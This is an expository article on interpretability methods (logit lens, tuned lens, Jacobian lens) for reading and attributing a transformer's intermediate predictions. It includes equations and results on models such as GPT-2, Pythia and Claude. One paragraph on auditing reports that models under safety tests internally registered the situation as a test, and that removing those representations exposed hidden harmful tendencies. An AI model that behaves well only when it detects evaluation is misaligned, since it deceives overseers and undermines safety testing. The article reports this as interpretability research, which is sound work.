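# Attributing a transformer's intermediate predictions to its components

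## How a transformer builds a prediction, and what is being asked

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities with a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer changes the same set of vectors, and the model computes its output only from the vectors that leave the last layer. But the vectors in the middle have the same length as the final ones, and researchers have found ways to turn them into predictions too. These intermediate predictions often look like steps toward the model's answer. Attributing an intermediate prediction means identifying which parts of the network produced it. This is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute by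 examining their parts.

Most of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, in which each piece of text can draw only on the text before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Tokens and the residual stream

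The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Models differ in how they split words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, 2020).

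From this point on the model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Let $h_l$ stand for the vector at one position after $l$ layers, and $F_l(h_l)$ for what the next layer contributes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Applying the rule from the embedding $h_0$ up to the last of $L$ layers gives

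$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

so the final vector is the embedding plus everything that the layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and most later work has taken over the term.

Because layers only add, a layer can remove an earlier layer's contribution only by adding the negative of that contribution. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a network do this, including neurons whose output points almost exactly opposite to their input.

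The terms of a sum also can't be recovered from the total alone, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 10 − 3. The residual stream sums far more terms than that. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The vector alone therefore does not show where its content came from. But anyone who runs an open model can record each term as the model adds it, and attribution starts from these recordings.

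### What the layers add

In each layer, a set of attention heads first runs in parallel, and each head adds its result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then takes in the updated vector and adds its own result. The symbol $F_l(h_l)$ combines all these contributions. It also simplifies slightly by omitting the vectors at earlier positions, which the attention heads take in too.

Attention heads move information between positions. Apart from a normalisation of its input, a head at position $i$ adds

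$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, h_j\, W_{OV}$$

in the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to one, and the head computes them by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at positions up to and including $i$. They settle which positions the head draws on. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which training fixes once for all prompts, settles what the head takes from those positions and in what form it arrives. In this way a head at the last word of a sentence can bring in something that the stream held at a name several words earlier.

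Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model computes a prediction at every position, but the next token comes from the prediction at the last one. For both reasons, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

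An MLP layer processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, often four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a learned set of input weights, then applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, $n_u$. The neuron contributes $n_u w_u$, where $w_u$ is a learned output vector, and the layer's contribution is the sum over its neurons. Because $w_u$ is fixed after training, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream, and only $n_u$ changes from prompt to prompt. An attention head has no fixed output vector, because what it adds depends on the vectors it attends to.

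A component is any part of the network that adds to the residual stream: a head, an MLP layer, or a neuron or direction within one. The vector it adds on a given input is its write. The sum above can then be split into individual writes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a general property of the architecture that the stream after any layer equals the initial vector plus the writes of all the components up to that point.

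### From the last vector to a probability

Two operations turn the final vector into scores for the next token:

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h_L)\, W_U$$

The first operation is a normalisation, which controls the vector's size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Llama 2 and many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. The second operation multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called its logit.

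The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities sum to one. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Researchers therefore often work with a logit difference, the logit of one token minus that of another. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so the difference of 1 between the first two tokens here makes the first about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

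The unembedding is a linear map, so without the normalisation, a researcher could multiply each write by $W_U$ separately and the resulting scores would add up exactly to the model's logits. The normalisation complicates this because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector.

### A reading at a middle layer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably first work out that the state is Texas. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the prompt is a convenient test of what the model computes in between.

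To look for "Texas" inside a model, researchers use a lens, a fixed map from the residual stream at a middle layer to scores over the vocabulary. Its scores at one layer and one token position are called a reading. Belrose and colleagues call the corresponding next-token distribution a latent prediction.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran the prompt through Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Using one such lens, the Jacobian lens, they obtained these top words at the last position, the word "is":

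| Layer | Highest-scoring word |
|---|---|
| 14–16 | "federal", "capitol", "federal" |
| 17–23 | "Illinois" or "city" |
| 24 | "Washington" |
| 25 | "Texas" |
| 26–30 | "Dallas" |
| 31 to output | "Austin" |

"Texas" becomes the top word before "Austin" does, and it also enters the top five earlier, at layer 23 rather than layer 26. This order is only weak evidence that the model reasons from the state to its capital, because "Texas" leads at just one layer, "Dallas" leads at the next five, and the list also includes "Illinois", which few people would count as a step in that reasoning. A list of top words also leaves out most of each reading, and this one comes from a single prompt in a fairly small model.

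### Four claims inside one attribution

Suppose that a researcher goes through the writes that make up the stream at layer 25 and finds one attention head whose write favours "Texas" more than any other. The natural conclusion is that this head supplied "Texas" and that the model went on from there to "Austin". It rests on four claims:

1. The reading reports a state of the model. This can fail because a lens is a map that researchers chose or trained, and some of what it returns may come from the map and not from the stream.
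2. The reading divides into shares owed to components. This can fail because the normalisation rescales every write by a factor that depends on all the writes together, so the shares add up only if someone holds that factor fixed.
3. The component with the largest share caused the reading. This can fail because a share is an entry in a sum, and it does not show what the other components would have written if this one had written something else.
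4. The model uses what is read. This can fail because a word may be recoverable from a vector at a place where no later computation depends on it.

A recording of one run is enough to compute a reading and, with the normalisation factor held fixed, its shares. Finding out what caused the reading, or whether the model used it, requires changing something inside the model and computing the rest again, because both questions concern what would have happened otherwise. Lincroft and colleagues make the same distinction between observational techniques, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which show what it uses.

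Someone who looks only at a lens's readings may overlook components that matter, as well as credit some that do not. Lincroft and colleagues and Zahedi and colleagues both warn that information later layers depend on may never appear among the lens's top words.

### What depends on the answer

Circuit analysis is the attempt to find the components, and the connections between them, that produce a given behaviour. Almost all of this work is assigning credit. Lindsey and colleagues do it with attribution graphs, diagrams of how internal features influenced one another on a single prompt. They treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

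Model editing starts from this kind of attribution. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists modifying internal mechanisms among the field's aims, along with monitoring models for dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in new situations. An engineer who wants to correct a fact by changing one component needs to know that the model's answers depend on that component. If the component only repeats what other components have already supplied, the edit may do very little.

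In auditing, what we conclude about a model from a reading has practical consequences. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to models undergoing safety tests and found words such as "fake" and "fictional" at middle layers, apparently because the models represented the situation as a test. When they removed the corresponding representations, the models sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had been hidden. An auditor who saw only the words would not know whether the models' good behaviour depended on those representations.

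## Reading a prediction from a middle layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest lens follows directly from the residual sum. At any layer $l$, the final vector equals the state reached so far plus everything that the later layers will add, so

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)\, W_U$$

The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

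The logit lens gives the scores the model would output if every layer after $l$ added nothing to the residual stream. It needs no training because it reuses the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. At the last layer, it returns the model's actual output.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens in 2020, ran the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and looked at the top token at each layer. In the earliest layers, this token sometimes made no sense. In slightly later layers, it was often wrong but sensible, such as "enormous" or "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "an aut", the top token changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" and later a comma, although the next word in the text was "billion". By the middle layers, GPT-2's final top token usually already ranked near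 the top.

The same post reported that the input seemed to vanish after a single layer, when the reading already looked more like the final output than like the input token. Two readers objected that the measure used for this comparison is not symmetric. When nostalgebraist measured from the input side, the change was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high given the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

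One prompt in the post repeated a phrase containing the word "plasma", so GPT-2 only had to copy the word. It did so correctly, but "plasma" ranked first in the readings only in the very last layers. The model must have held enough information to copy the word, at least at the earlier position. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, likewise notes that a layer where the logit lens does badly may still contain the answer in a form that another method could decode.

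The logit lens would not work on every possible network. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the unembedding would then produce nonsense for the middle layers. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why this does not happen. Each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates is the easiest thing for a network to learn. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. These are only tendencies, so they do not guarantee that the method will work on a particular model. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats this as the method's critical limitation, since the logit lens assumes that a middle state is already in the format that the output layer expects.

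### Where the logit lens fails

The assumption broke down within a year. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and could extract little from it. A variant of the lens keeps the model's last layer and runs it directly on the middle state:

$$\text{Norm}\big(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big)\, W_U$$

This helped only in part. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

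They found a different problem in BLOOM and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of these models, the logit lens's top token was often the input token, so at the word "is" the lens would return "is". This may accurately reflect something in the stream, since the embedding put the input token there, but it doesn't predict the next word. The kind of information the lens returns therefore varies between models and between layers of the same model.

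Even where the readings look sensible, they can be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged over a large sample of text. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model's final output gives to token $v$, averaged over all positions in the sample, and let $q_l(v)$ be the same average for the lens at layer $l$. The lens is unbiased if the two agree for every token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they disagree:

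$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

The bias is zero when the distributions match. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. Their average probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the final output, and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the lens's output. The first token contributes +0.5, the second −0.25 and the third nothing, so the bias is 0.25 bits.

The logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A bias of 4 bits means that a typical token has 16 times as much probability in the final output as in the readings. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues measured a bias of 0.0068 bits in the final output of EleutherAI's 160-million-parameter Pythia model relative to that of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

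This bias matters if we want to describe the successive readings as a model changing its mind. A rational person can't know in advance which way new evidence will move their beliefs, because anyone who expects to become more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. Biased readings do move in a predictable direction. If the lens gives "the" an average probability of 1 per cent at layer 20 and the final output gives it 4 per cent, an observer who hasn't seen the prompt can expect its probability to rise, and would make money in the long run by betting on "the" at layer 20's odds. Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't interpret such a trajectory as a belief being updated.

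An unbiased trajectory passes this test, but the test is weak. A lens that returned the average distribution $p(v)$ at every position of every prompt would be unbiased, yet its output would contain no information about the prompt.

### Drift and outlier dimensions

Part of the trouble is that layers don't encode information in the same way. Belrose and colleagues compared layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices, which measure how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together across many inputs. The matrices differed more the further apart the layers were, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply even from those of the layers shortly before it. They call this change across layers representational drift. Because the unembedding fits the final layer's format, it may decode states from earlier layers incorrectly.

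A few dimensions also vary far more than the others and are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of these outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. When Belrose and colleagues excluded them, the remaining drift was smooth. Outliers can distort a reading on their own, because a couple of very large entries can almost entirely determine the factor by which the final normalisation rescales the vector.

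### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for these problems in two steps. The first concerns the choice of zero as a stand-in for the later updates. If those updates are far from zero on average, the output layer never meets a vector like $h_l$ alone in normal operation, and its response to one may be meaningless. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned constant vector $b_l$ for each layer, which can take the place of what the later layers usually contribute:

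$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$$

The second step deals with drift. A learned matrix $A_l$ converts the state from the format of layer $l$ into the format of the last layer, which gives

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(h_l A_l + b_l)$$

A linear map followed by a constant shift is called an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ the translator for layer $l$. The model, including its unembedding, stays frozen. In the largest GPT-2, the matrix $A_l$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 80 million. In their experience, a new unembedding also took longer to train and often predicted worse.

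Each translator starts as the identity, so that the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training then adjusts it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\text{final output} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over positions in ordinary text. Unlike in the measure of bias, the comparison here happens at each position before the averaging, so a lens can do well only by matching the model prompt by prompt. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

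The translator is trained to match the model's own final distribution rather than to predict the word that actually comes next. A translator trained on the actual next word could use anything in the state that correlates with that word, so its predictions might reflect information that the model never uses. Training it to match the model's output doesn't reward it for using such information.

However, the tuned lens's translator is trained to predict the result of the later layers, so it can do some of their computation itself. For example, a middle state might encode only "capital" and "Texas", which a later layer combines into "Austin". If an affine map can approximate that step, "Austin" may appear in the tuned lens's reading before any layer has written it in the output format. A tuned-lens reading is therefore best understood as a forecast of the output from the state at layer $l$, while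 a logit-lens reading shows what that state already holds in the output format. The Jacobian lens, which produced the "Texas" reading for the Dallas prompt, also takes later layers into account, but through their average first-order effect.

### How well the tuned lens predicts

Belrose and colleagues judged the readings by their perplexity on the actual next token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so a model that always spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 50. On every model family they tried, with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens. Its results also varied less between models from separate training runs. On BLOOM, it was better both with and without keeping the last layer, which suggests that the two corrections do different things.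 The tuned lens also had much lower bias, as expected from its training.

A further experiment applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to the state at another layer. The loss rose only modestly when the layers were close together, so nearby layers seem to share most of their format. The increase was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the increase and covariance similarity. It was also larger when a translator trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

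Belrose and colleagues also found that translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as translators trained directly on Vicuna. On one set of conversations, they found no significant difference between the two.

Low perplexity shows that a translator can predict the model's output from a hidden state, but not that the model relies on the same features as the translator. Belrose and colleagues ran separate causal tests, which broadly supported the view that it does.

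### One running guess

The success of these lenses supports iterative inference, the view that a transformer's stream holds one running guess about the next token and each layer improves it a little. The tuned lens's predictions fit this view, since their perplexity falls from layer to layer and they tend to approach the final output smoothly.

There is also a theoretical argument, which Belrose and colleagues adapt from work on image classifiers. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from applying the final classifier to a state $h$. For small updates, the loss at the end is approximately

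$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} \Big\langle F_j(h_j),\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \Big\rangle$$

Each term is the inner product of a layer's update with the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the final loss, so it should favour updates that point at least partly against the gradient.

In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95 per cent of the time at every layer, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. A magnitude of 0.05 is much more than chance would produce between vectors with over eight million entries, where even −0.0006 is unusual. Even so, the part of an update that directly lowers the loss accounts for at most a quarter of one per cent of the update's squared length. The rest could be preparing information for later layers or later positions, and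 this result doesn't show that it belongs to a guess about the next token.

If each layer only refines a guess, removing one should do little harm. Belrose and colleagues deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy, though interfering with the first layer was again catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues explain this robustness differently. Because every layer adds to a shared stream, a signal can take many short routes through the network, and the model may behave like a group of small networks that vote on the output. Such a group would also withstand the loss of one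 member, so these experiments can't distinguish one running guess from a collection of separate guesses.

### Smooth refinement or separate stages

Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing. The first layers join word fragments into whole words and names. The next group builds up features of the text, and from about the halfway point the model turns these into candidate predictions. The last layers sharpen the result by removing what is no longer needed. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are fuzzy and stages can overlap. Part of their evidence for the second stage is that the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final output in those layers.

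That evidence depends on which lens is used. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 families. They then compared the directions in which neighbouring layers' translators change the state most. The similarity between these directions rose, stayed nearly level and then fell across the layers, so they divided each model into three phases. The table shows how often each lens's top token matched the model's final top token.

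| Phase | Average share of layers | Tuned lens matches | Logit lens matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20–35% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Last | 21% | still rising | 30–50% |

With the tuned lens, the match rate rises steadily through all three phases in all eight models. With the logit lens alone, the model would appear to have almost no prediction for the first four fifths of its depth and then suddenly form one. Most of the late jump seen with the logit lens therefore seems to come from later layers changing the format of a prediction that an affine map could already recover.

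The three phases deserve some caution because the procedure searches for one boundary in each half of the network, so it would divide any profile with a single hump into three. The phases also describe the translators, and only indirectly the model. Lombardo and colleagues tested the single-hump assumption and found it fitted well, but they call their interpretation correlational because they did not intervene on the models.

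Experiments that don't use a lens also show a change at mid-depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on a small sample of school mathematics problems, with further checks on other Llama and Qwen models. They skipped one layer at a time at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later computation considerably, while skipping one in the second half made almost no difference there, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered just as much as earlier ones for the token the model was about to produce. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the current prediction. Their logit-lens readings start converging on the output at about the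 same depth, but given the results on Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, that agreement is weaker support than the skipping experiments.

The two studies differ on what the extra layers in a larger model do. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from a small Qwen2.5 model to a large one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the large model spread the same computation evenly over more layers. Lombardo and colleagues found that the first and last phases take up a nearly fixed number of layers, and that almost all the extra layers go to the middle phase. The two studies used quite different measurements, so both findings could be roughly right.

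Sharp boundaries also appear in some diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly revising many positions at once. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that predictions form abruptly at particular layers in two large diffusion models, but gradually across the layers of two small ones. The study used the logit lens, so a late change of format could explain the abruptness here too.

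On balance, recent work supports the view that a trained lens's predictions improve gradually through the layers, and that what the layers do does change around the middle. It gives much less support to a series of cleanly separated stages. The earliest readings are harder to interpret because the tuned lens itself can supply some of their content.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the", made up more than 75 per cent of the top tokens at the first layer but only about a third of the model's final choices. Later layers replaced about 60 to 80 per cent of the early top tokens. Gupta and colleagues infer that the model begins with a statistical guess and refines it as it processes more context. With the logit lens,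 they found mostly rare tokens in the same early layers.

A tuned lens would show frequent words if the state encoded such a guess. It would also show them if the state gave the translator so little usable information that the lowest loss came from returning the model's average output, in which frequent words rank highest. Gupta and colleagues point out that the pattern occurs only in early layers, whereas a flaw in the training loss should affect all of them. But a lens that falls back on the average would also do so mainly in early layers. In a better test, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most common top token in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B. This is fair evidence that the state itself favours the word, though they tested only one token and left the other frequent words at full weight.

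On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens showed the permitted answers rising to the top in the first half of the network, after which the model seemed to choose among them. Gupta and colleagues could check this transition by intervening. They took the vector at the last position from a run on a sentiment question, answered with "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" beyond a certain depth. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch in three of the four models. It failed on Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked among the top tokens although it was not a permitted answer.

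Most of the smooth curves in this literature are averages over many prompts. An average can rise smoothly even if the answer appears suddenly on each prompt, provided the layer varies between prompts, and it varies a lot. Gupta and colleagues found that words like "the" and "of" first became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. When Pythia 6.9B recalled a fact whose answer was a three-token name, the first token emerged at around layer 27 of 32, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Attribution starts from one reading on one prompt, and an average curve can't show whether the answer on that prompt had built up over twenty layers or had just appeared.

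## Whether a layer has one prediction: the Jacobian lens and disagreement between lenses

Two lenses can give different top words for the same vector. On the Dallas prompt, the tuned lens might return "Austin" at a layer where the logit lens returns "Texas", and it isn't obvious which to call the model's prediction at that layer. The Jacobian lens, which produced the "Texas" reading in Gemma-3-4B-it, adds another complication. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to find the words that a middle state tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text, rather than to predict the next token.

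### How the Jacobian lens works

A small change to the vector at layer $l$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers. It shifts the final vector at the same position and, through the attention heads, the final vectors at later positions. The Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{l,t}$ is a matrix that describes the shift at position $t'$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit change in the $j$-th number of the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix:

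$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The average covers the source positions $t$, the target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to pretraining data. The result is one matrix per layer, which the lens then applies on every prompt:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

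Vectors are columns in this notation, so matrices multiply them from the left. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix $I$, the formula becomes $\text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_l))$, which is the logit lens with its scores turned into probabilities.

The residual sum shows what else the Jacobian lens takes into account. At the source position itself, where $t' = t$, differentiating the sum gives

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_l} = I + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} \frac{\partial F_k(h_k)}{\partial h_l}$$

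The identity matrix represents the state passing unchanged to the last layer, and the other terms represent the later layers' responses to it. The logit lens keeps only the identity. The Jacobian lens also includes the responses, averaged and to first order. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term, so it leaves out anything the later layers would add regardless of the state.

Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the penultimate layer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Holding the attention weights fixed and counting only effects at the current position gave broadly similar results. Ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests.

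### What averaging keeps and what it removes

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. Suppose that a direction in the residual stream represents Texas, and that the model has to name the state's capital in one context in ten. In those contexts, adding one unit of this direction raises only the logit of "Austin", by 3. In all other contexts, it raises only the logit of "Texas", by 1. On a prompt about the capital, that prompt's own Jacobian would point to "Austin". But the Jacobian lens uses the average effect, which is 0.9 for "Texas" and 0.3 for "Austin", so it favours "Texas" even on that prompt.

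Gurnee and colleagues describe what remains after averaging as a disposition to verbalise a concept. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) regard the averaging as the core of the method for the same reason, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the Anthropic work.

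In the example, however, the average describes neither kind of context correctly. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this objection in general form. A Jacobian is accurate only for small changes near the state where someone computed it, and an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. They work out what the average does pick up. For a direction $v$ of length one,

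$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\, \rho_\tau(v)\, \rho_c(v)$$

$a(v)$ is the average size of the shift in the final vectors when the state moves one unit along $v$. $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the fraction of that size that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. If "Texas" and "Austin" correspond to perpendicular directions in the example, the average size is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$. The averaged shift has length $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.95$, so $\rho_c$ is about 0.79. A direction that raised a word in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the other half would have $\rho_c = 0$, so the lens would not detect it, no matter how strongly the model relied on it.

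The lens therefore favours content with large effects that stay similar across later words and across contexts. A document's topic fits this description better than a word's part of speech, which changes from one word to the next. Ostrow and colleagues tested their account on small two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences with three hidden variables. They varied one factor at a time, and the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. They have not tested it on a full-sized language model.

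Other researchers average less. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that holding certain nonlinear operations fixed yields a linear map that reproduces a model's output almost exactly, but each map is specific to one input. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a compromise that sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the results.

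### Causal effects or correlations

Gurnee and colleagues contrast their lens, which measures effects, with the tuned lens, which can use anything in the state that correlates with the output. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that under certain assumptions the two approaches give the same matrix. Let $f(h)$ be the average final vector at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the state $h$. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, then

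$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\ \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to $f(h)$. The Jacobian lens would still differ from the tuned lens, which has a constant term and is fitted only to the output distribution at the current position.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer states are far from Gaussian, since a few dimensions take extreme values. Yan and colleagues give a formula for the error this causes. In the open model Qwen3-8B, they found that both this error and the error from treating the network as linear were smaller in layers closer to the output. This could help explain why the lens does badly in early layers.

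A further gap would remain even with Gaussian states, because the output depends on more than the one state. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same theorem to motivate another lens, note this dependence. On the Dallas prompt, the vectors at earlier words probably carry information about Texas too. A linear fit can attribute to the vector at "is" effects that come from those other vectors, while the Jacobian holds them fixed. The distinction between effects and correlations therefore still holds, though it is less sharp than it first appears.

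### Where the lenses agree and disagree

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number its layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way through. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red", much as the Dallas prompt requires "Texas" before "Austin".

| Lens | Top words on the "Mars" prompt |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
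| Logit lens | fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's behaviour "skipping ahead". They suggest that the lens picks up early signs of what kind of word is coming and then returns the most likely word of that kind. The Jacobian lens gave "color" at around the same depth, and "red" is a common colour, so such a guess could easily be right. The tuned lens's output therefore doesn't show that the model had found the answer by layer 38. On some prompts, the intermediate word did appear in the tuned lens's list, but below the predicted output.

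For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate words that appeared neither in the input nor as the predicted output. They scored each lens by how high it ranked the intermediate word at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step facts and word associations and by a large one on translation, order of operations, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens did worst, recovering almost nothing for associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was only a full stop or a line break.

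This test favours a lens that doesn't anticipate the output, because it counts only words that differ from the output. Gurnee and colleagues, who invented the Jacobian lens and ran this test, also measured how closely each lens matched the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The missing constant term may be part of the reason. The researchers consider the Jacobian lens's poor forecasts a strength because they want to see intermediate steps.

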